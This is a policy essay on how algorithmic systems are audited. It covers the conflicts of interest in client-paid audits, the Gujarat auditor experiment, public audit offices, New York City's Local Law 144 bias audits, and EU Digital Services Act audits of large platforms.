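An internal team can sometimes stop a bad product. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. That case made headlines in 2018, but the public rarely learns what internal auditors found or whether anyone acted on it.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that internal auditors work from the company's own principles and legal risks, so they tend to overlook people who are affected by a product but don't buy it. For example, a company that sells policing software listens to police departments, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something quite different. Internal critics also risk losing their jobs. The paper cites Google's dismissal of researchers who had tried to publish criticism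 of large language models.

### What outsiders add

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether errors differed by race. It measured this only after the outside study *Gender Shades*, and in 2019 it reported that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. NIST had far better access than the outside researchers, and Raji and colleagues count its earlier omission as a failure of the official tests.

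Outsiders can also audit a system again after the company says it has dealt with a problem. Repeated audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

Outside auditors face some legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. A US federal court has held that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Other courts had taken different views, and a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said the law still "hangs as a specter over the work we do".

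Some laws give only academics special access. Raji and colleagues object that academics need findings that are new to their field, which may not be the findings that affected people need. They would give law firms, journalists and public interest groups access too.

Regulators face fewer legal obstacles, and official inspectors can examine systems that outsiders could hardly test. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in February that Dutch justice ministry inspectors had criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending. The service uses its algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year. Its director said that much needed to be done. Many regulators lack the staff for such work. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2022, would have created 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission for this reason.

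### When the audited party chooses and pays

Two American companies that sell software for screening job candidates, pymetrics and HireVue, hired outside auditors. The pymetrics auditors examined the company's code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company helped frame their questions, and several of its employees co-wrote the resulting paper. Many researchers signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics was marketing the work as a "third-party audit". But the paper reported its methods and results in full, so critics could judge what the auditors had and hadn't tested.

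HireVue hired ORCAA, a specialist audit firm. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation of only one of HireVue's candidate assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. HireVue publicized the results itself, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This doesn't mean that ORCAA wrote anything untrue, but a client that sets the questions and controls publication can get a flattering result even from an honest auditor.

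Raji and colleagues conclude that such an audit may be indistinguishable in practice from one the company performs itself. They also review evidence from other industries, where researchers have studied the problem for longer. Car owners who can choose their own emissions inspector choose lenient ones. Testing stations that also sell other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed the limits. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. The evidence that making clients change auditors regularly helps is mixed, because a new auditor also knows less about the client.

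### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more honest audits comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there had been required to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plants hired and paid these auditors, so they would be second-party auditors in the usual AI classification, although the paper's title uses the term "third-party".

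Plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
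- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

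Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new rules reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and still found more truthful reporting under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

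About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

### Would the same rules work for AI?

Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common fund pays the auditors. The trial can't isolate the effect of the common fund, because every plant in the treatment group received the whole package of changes. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if plants could choose their auditors. They also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

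The conflict of interest in AI auditing is much the same, as software companies have no obvious reason to be less inclined than dye works to prefer a lenient auditor. The re-checks would be harder to copy, because two honest auditors of a tool like COMPAS can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different definitions of fairness, whereas technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar figures. Only 7 percent of the auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* used a standardised framework and tools. Unless a regulator first chooses the measure, re-checks would penalise auditors for differences in method as well as for dishonesty.

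In one respect, an AI audit is easier to check than an audit of factory emissions. If the company keeps a copy of the model as it was when first audited, a second auditor can run the same inputs through it and should get nearly the same answers. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading won't match one taken ten days later.

The fall in pollution is the Gujarat result least likely to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's regulator had a list of 2,771 plants from which the researchers could select their sample, and it could fine plants, close them or cut off their electricity. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on more reliable reports. Nobody has a comparable list of the companies using AI to screen applicants or tenants, and many AI audits are never sent to a regulator. Copying the Gujarat rules would probably make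 AI audits more truthful wherever a law prescribes a definite measurement, but there is much less reason to expect the AI systems themselves to improve unless an authority acts on the results.

### Public audit offices

Public audit offices have some of what the Gujarat trial introduced, since the agency they examine neither chooses nor pays them. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, reported on how New York City governed its own use of AI. His auditors looked at a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". They made three recommendations to the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DiNapoli's office has separately audited how the city enforces its hiring-tool law.

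The Comptroller's follow-up of August 27, summarised by Smart Cities Dive, found that the office had "partially implemented" all three by April 2026. The office still had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for complaints from the public. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. A city spokesperson said officials were reviewing the recommendations and pointed to the record number of algorithmic tools documented in the city's annual report that March. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which city law required by June, had six budgeted posts but had announced little else.

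An audited office can refuse to make any changes. New York City's own comptroller audited the city's MyCity services portal and found that an associated AI chatbot did not give consistently accurate information. The city had spent more than $100 million on the programme. The Office of Technology and Innovation disagreed with every recommendation and changed nothing, according to the comptroller's summary (New York City Comptroller, 2025).

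For *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which only 5 percent appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations did not know whether 35 percent of the systems in use were meeting expectations, in some cases because they had never set a goal. They also rated the risk of their own systems, and a lower rating would spare them some of the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Court relied on what the organisations told it, so the actual situation could be worse.

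The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) also examines individual systems. Its May 2026 report on the Ministry of Justice and Security has a section on a police algorithm called iTrechter. Weeks later, in its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), parliament's digital affairs committee (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken) questioned the Court about that report and others. An audit office that can only make recommendations needs this kind of follow-up from parliament, as Bovens observed.

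Much of public auditors' work on AI concerns planning. Twelve national audit offices jointly compared their countries' readiness for AI and found that a shortage of specialists was holding public bodies back (National Audit Office of Lithuania, *International audit*, 2026).

### Accreditation and standards

Accreditation is a formal judgment, usually by a non-governmental body, that an auditor is competent. A licence comes from the state, and practising without one is normally illegal. Raji and colleagues found accreditation schemes in every industry they surveyed where the audited party selects and pays an outside auditor. They favour accrediting AI auditors too, but are cautious about licences, which tend to reduce the number of practitioners without clearly improving their work. The evidence for training is better. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed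 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

The main international certification scheme for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. National accreditation bodies approve certification bodies, which audit and certify organisations. A 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) calls ISO/IEC 42001 a low bar because it covers an organisation's processes and documents and does not test how any deployed system behaves.

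Practitioners have also formed an International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, and the market is growing even though there are no agreed qualifications. In 2024 the UK government counted 524 firms in the country that supplied AI assurance, a broad category that includes audits, and 84 of them specialised in it. In the survey of auditors for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, formal accreditation came near the bottom of 13 regulatory priorities, although 95 percent of respondents wanted the law to require audits.

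Credentials do not guarantee accurate audits. Auditors in Gujarat misreported 29 percent of readings even though they had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. They also could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports.

### The Global South

In much of the world, nobody pays for an audit at all. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard reported finding fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Other researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

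They counted only second- and third-party work. They defined an audit as a structured, independent assessment of a specific system that is in use or close to it. The assessment had to examine the system's training data, behaviour or impacts and produce documented findings. They excluded journalism, advocacy and studies of whole countries' readiness for AI. By their strictest definition, the total is about ten to fifteen.

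The cases listed involve several kinds of auditors. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta and found that its training data was contaminated. Court-appointed experts established that the city of Buenos Aires had used a facial recognition system, meant only for finding fugitives, to search for more than 15,000 people not on the fugitive list. Three academic audits in India tested commercial face and speech recognition. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana, could not get access, and published its methods and human rights findings instead.

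The total depends on debatable choices. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with Eticas, an organisation that performs audits, and their list includes thirteen lighter assessments that Eticas made in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. A Chilean university group assessed more than a dozen other systems. Counted individually, these two sets alone would exceed twenty, so the headline figure holds only if each set counts as one case. The list also includes two unpublished Eticas audits. The count covers only what one team could find, and that team would benefit if funders began to require audits. Even three times as many audits would be very few for regions that hold most of the world's population.

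One of the two unreleased audits examined a national child welfare system that scored 3.9 million children, and found that in practice the system detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the public learned of the findings only six years later, without the name of the country. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the third audit Eticas completed in Latin America, of Robot Laura, which predicts when Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate. That report is public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that development banks and foundations could commission far more audits, because they fund many of the region's systems. They write that no major funder yet makes an independent evaluation a condition of its grants or loans.

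## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

Few organisations pay for audits voluntarily. In July 2023 New York City became the first place to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Employers there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. More than a hundred audits have since appeared online, but most employers have not published any, and it's very hard to tell which of them were required to.

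### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, category or recommendation. The law applies if an employer or employment agency uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined these phrases in a 2023 rule. The software must use a technique in which a computer at least partly works out which inputs matter and how much. A limit that a programmer typed in, like the age limit iTutorGroup allegedly used, would fall outside the law.

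Under the rule, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer chooses interviewees by a tool's score, a recruiter's rating and years of experience. The law applies if the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, but not if each counts for a third. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

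The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the company can still choose and pay its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Age and disability are optional. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a gap among high scorers, because a model can pass the four-fifths rule with a cutoff near the middle and fail it with a higher one.

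The employer must post a summary in the jobs section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. The rule expressly allows employers not to offer a different selection process, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting one.

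*§ 20-872 Penalties*, in the New York City Administrative Code, sets a penalty of up to $500 for an employer's first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is failing to give notice. After 244 days of using an unaudited tool, an employer penalized at the maximum rate would owe $365,000, the amount iTutorGroup paid.

### No passing score

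An employer can publish audit results that show large disparities and still comply. The department's rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only three of the 12 Asian women do, an impact ratio of 0.33. These groups are far too small to prove discrimination, but neither the law nor the rule requires an employer with such figures to investigate them or stop using the tool.

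Other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the city's own, and rejected applicants can sue. According to Wright and colleagues, publicity under Local Law 144 was expected to lead applicants to avoid biased tools, make employers fear enforcement under the other laws, and force vendors to sell fairer products.

The same publicity gives employers a reason to withhold their audit results, and those with the worst results have the strongest reason. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and give a future plaintiff evidence, or withhold it and risk a city fine. Wright and colleagues think a lawyer might reasonably advise withholding it, since a federal discrimination suit can cost much more than the fine.

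### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Students who found nothing had often clicked through 17 or more pages.

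The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, with different implications under the city's rule. The result therefore doesn't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law.

| Why a search finds nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
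| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the rule says "clear and conspicuous" |

All seven cases look the same to an outsider. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply. The figure of 18 out of 391 isn't a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers use a tool that the law covers.

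The sample was also unusual. It came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. It also included some employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the count. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted a report.

Researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer stating its opinion that the law did not cover its tool.

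There are signs that some employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below that level. Several audit firms said that clients whose tools were covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers are hiding bias.

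### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules on automated hiring. The six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching, partly because the city kept no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job position separately. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

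Of the 116 audits, 53 percent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with only nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit reports many ratios. An audit laid out like the department's example reports 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. Three are always 1, because the most selected group in each set is the benchmark for the others. If each of the remaining 20 independently had a 3.5 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't independent, but the more groups an auditor reports, the more likely it is that at least one ratio will fall below 0.8.

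Many of those groups are small. In one of the department's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Chance may explain some of the low ratios, since Gerchick and colleagues found none in comparisons of men with women overall, where the groups are largest. But it may not explain all of them. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's.

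The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but a tool could reject every Native American applicant without it showing in the published ratios. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20 percent of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Some auditors also calculated the ratio differently from the law's definition. The ratio should never exceed 1, but 54 percent of audits reported at least one that did. Most of these were audits of HireVue's tools by the audit firm DCI Consulting Group, whose way of aggregating data sometimes made a less selected group the benchmark. This raises the other groups' ratios. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 45 percent, the third has a ratio of 0.75 against the first group but 0.9 against the second.

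### Pooled and invented data

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning results from real applicants. The law allows an auditor to combine such data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling can conceal a serious problem at one company. Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. Other employers set up the same tool differently and together select 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The combined ratio is 0.96, and the first employer can publish that figure as its own.

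Readers of an audit report often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained figures that appeared to come from the same analyses. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which the law allows. But such a report may give someone applying to JetBlue very little information about how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

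Another 16 percent of the reports used test data, which the rule allows when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't define how much is enough. In some of these audits, the scores came from a random number generator. If the generator doesn't use race or sex, every large group gets about the same scores, so the impact ratios are close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. For the remaining 9 percent of reports, the researchers couldn't tell what kind of data the auditor used.

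Basic facts were often missing as well. The law requires employers to publish the date when they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find it for 86 percent of the audits, and for 62 percent they couldn't find the job the tool was for. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the first could no longer compare them.

Companies made broad claims despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, the audit firm where Lam and colleagues work, declared that a matching tool sold by Eightfold had "passed" various standards, even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the firm in which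 a tool failed. A tool can't pass or fail Local Law 144 on its ratios, so any such verdict rests on a standard the auditor chose.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for at least some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. Auditors must report how many people have missing information, but they exclude these people from the ratios.

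Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change the results. For each group in turn, they assumed that every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to that group. The lowest possible selection rate is the one in which the tool rejected all of those applicants, and the highest is the one in which it selected them all:

selected / (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

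Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known members of a group, another 50 applicants are of unknown group, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.5. The audit would report a ratio of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which is above 0.8. But if all 50 unknown applicants belong to the group, its true selection rate could be as low as 45/150, or 0.30, if none of them were selected, and as high as 95/150, or about 0.63, if all of them were. Dividing by 0.5 gives a ratio between 0.6 and about 1.27.

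At the top of that range, a rate of 0.63, this group would have the highest selection rate and become the benchmark. The group with the rate of 0.5 would then have a ratio of 0.79 and would fail the four-fifths rule instead.

Of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate a lower bound, 70 percent had one below 0.8. The true ratios may be higher, because the calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely and describe the bounds as a demonstration. When they made the milder assumption that the missing applicants are distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share with a lower bound below 0.8 fell to 28 percent. They doubt this assumption too, because their reading of earlier research suggested that people with missing data differ from the rest.

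The next table applies several assumptions to the same example, keeping the top group's rate at 0.5.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audit does | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All belong to this group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Half belong to this group, as among known applicants | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Any number may belong, but the tool selected exactly 20 of the 50 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

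The last row doesn't require guessing anyone's race or sex. Whoever runs the tool can usually tell how many of the unknown applicants it selected, and publishing that number would greatly narrow the range. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report it, but Local Law 144 doesn't require them to.

### How the city enforced the law

The department began enforcement on July 5, 2023. Its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report employers. Then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that the department enforces the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Six months later, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

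The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, but left open whether each was an actual breach. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor asked for the help available from the city's technology office.

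Its auditors also made test complaints by calling 311, the city's information line. Operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls, so they never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits, including some that Gerchick and colleagues criticised. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance. Both firms stand to gain if employers worry about enforcement, but their accounts of the Comptroller's findings agree on the main points.

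In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, and most people who called about one would not have got through. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complainants and better reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's office had found.

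The choice of companies to review had a similar weakness. The 32 names came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. Employers that had at least tried to comply might therefore have their work checked, while those that had published nothing would face a review only if somebody complained.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since the department had already examined 32 companies drawn from published lists.

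Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office found such actions rare, with no follow-up to make sure employers had fixed the problems. Neither they nor DLA Piper mentions any fines.

### New enforcers and new proposals in 2026

Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026. He previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing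 laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

In one week in February, the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies as part of a campaign against predatory practices (*DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers*, 2026). Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, but Wright and colleagues had found no audits from any of them. The department could send a similar letter asking each agency which hiring tools it uses and how much weight it gives their scores. The answers would help establish how many employers and agencies the law actually covers.

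New York City Council has also taken up the subject again. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, but a study doesn't change what employers must do. Introduction 2602, a bill before the council in October, would go much further. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects to the bill on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, saying it would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system, even for low-risk uses. If that description is right, a hiring tool's vendor would need the validation before its first sale, however much weight an employer later gave to the scores.

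## How are online platforms and leading AI companies audited?

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online services and publishes a list of those that must have audits. New York City, by contrast, doesn't know which employers its bias-audit law covers. In the United States, six leading AI companies have made a voluntary promise to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

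A service qualifies for the EU list if more than 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies on the list are not American. The Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, classing it as a search engine. ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, so its first audit is still to come.

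### What the auditor has to decide

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each listed service to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes that the service pays for the audit. This creates the same conflict of interest as in other audits that clients pay for.

The auditor goes through the act's obligations one by one. Some are specific, such as the requirement that a platform promptly tell someone who reported illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Others are more open-ended. Articles 34 and 35 require a service to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. A recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, can contribute to any of these risks.

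For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or explains why it can't reach a conclusion. The auditor normally gives an overall opinion too. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must add recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The service then publishes an "audit implementation report" in which it explains how it will act on the recommendations or why it won't.

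The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but only after it finds for itself that the company broke the law, so a negative audit opinion does not automatically lead to a fine.

### Three rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG performs some of these audits, so it has an interest in making the system look useful. Auditors gave a negative overall opinion to 16 of 19 services in the 2024 round and 19 of 23 in the 2025 round. Of the other four services in 2025, the adult webcam site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

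A few failures can make an overall opinion negative. Among opinions on individual obligations, the negative share fell from 11 to 6 percent between the two rounds, and the positive share rose from 72 to 79 percent. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but the rounds are not fully comparable because four of the services in the second were new. The positive, negative and "with comments" shares also add up to 100 percent, so they must leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. The percentages therefore look better if an auditor declines to judge a doubtful case than if the auditor judges it negatively.

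Auditors also differ in how they work. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative opinions in 2024 but had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025. This change may be exaggerated, because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the act and KPMG counted that opinion for every obligation in the article. X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations, although KPMG counted no negative opinions on individual obligations. Facebook and Instagram had received no overall opinion because of such investigations.

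Platforms most often failed the clearly defined duty to notify people who report content, with 43 percent of audit reports giving a negative opinion on it in 2025. Auditors gave no negative opinions on the recommender system rules, although KPMG says platforms still explain too little about how much weight they give each factor.

Readers of audit reports often can't tell how an auditor tested compliance with an obligation. Auditors may test a company's controls, meaning the procedures meant to keep it compliant, or test the results directly. KPMG found that many reports did not consistently state the approach for each obligation. Booking.com's auditors mainly tested results. Zalando's auditors never found the controls sufficient to rely on, and for a relatively large share of obligations they lacked the evidence to form an opinion. Solarova and Pecher (2026) wrote in January that little was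 known about how DSA auditors work or how effective they are.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the third-round reports available on December 1, 2026, when others were still coming out. Most companies now compare their child-safety measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

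### Did the Commission's enforcement draw on the audits?

DSA fines totaled €870 million by early December 2026, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). Two Chinese marketplaces, AliExpress and Temu, owed 86 percent of that. The table compares the Commission's action against four companies with what their auditors had said.

| Company | Auditors' opinions | Commission's action |
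|---|---|---|
| X | 2024: negative on systemic risks. 2025: no conclusion on matters under investigation | €120 million fine in December 2025 over transparency |
| AliExpress | 2024: no opinion on systemic risks | €550 million fine related to illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | €200 million fine, and preliminary findings in November 2026 over unsafe products |
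| TikTok | 2024: no opinion on systemic risks | Binding commitments on advertising in 2025, and a preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |

No published negative opinion in these cases visibly led to a penalty on the same point. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) follows the case of X most closely. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports appeared. FTI Consulting, then X's auditor, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but didn't provide it.

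FTI also criticised how X had assessed its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with the auditor. It hired BDO for the next round, and BDO gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. The Commission later fined X over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges. Its investigation into systemic risk was still open when Albert wrote.

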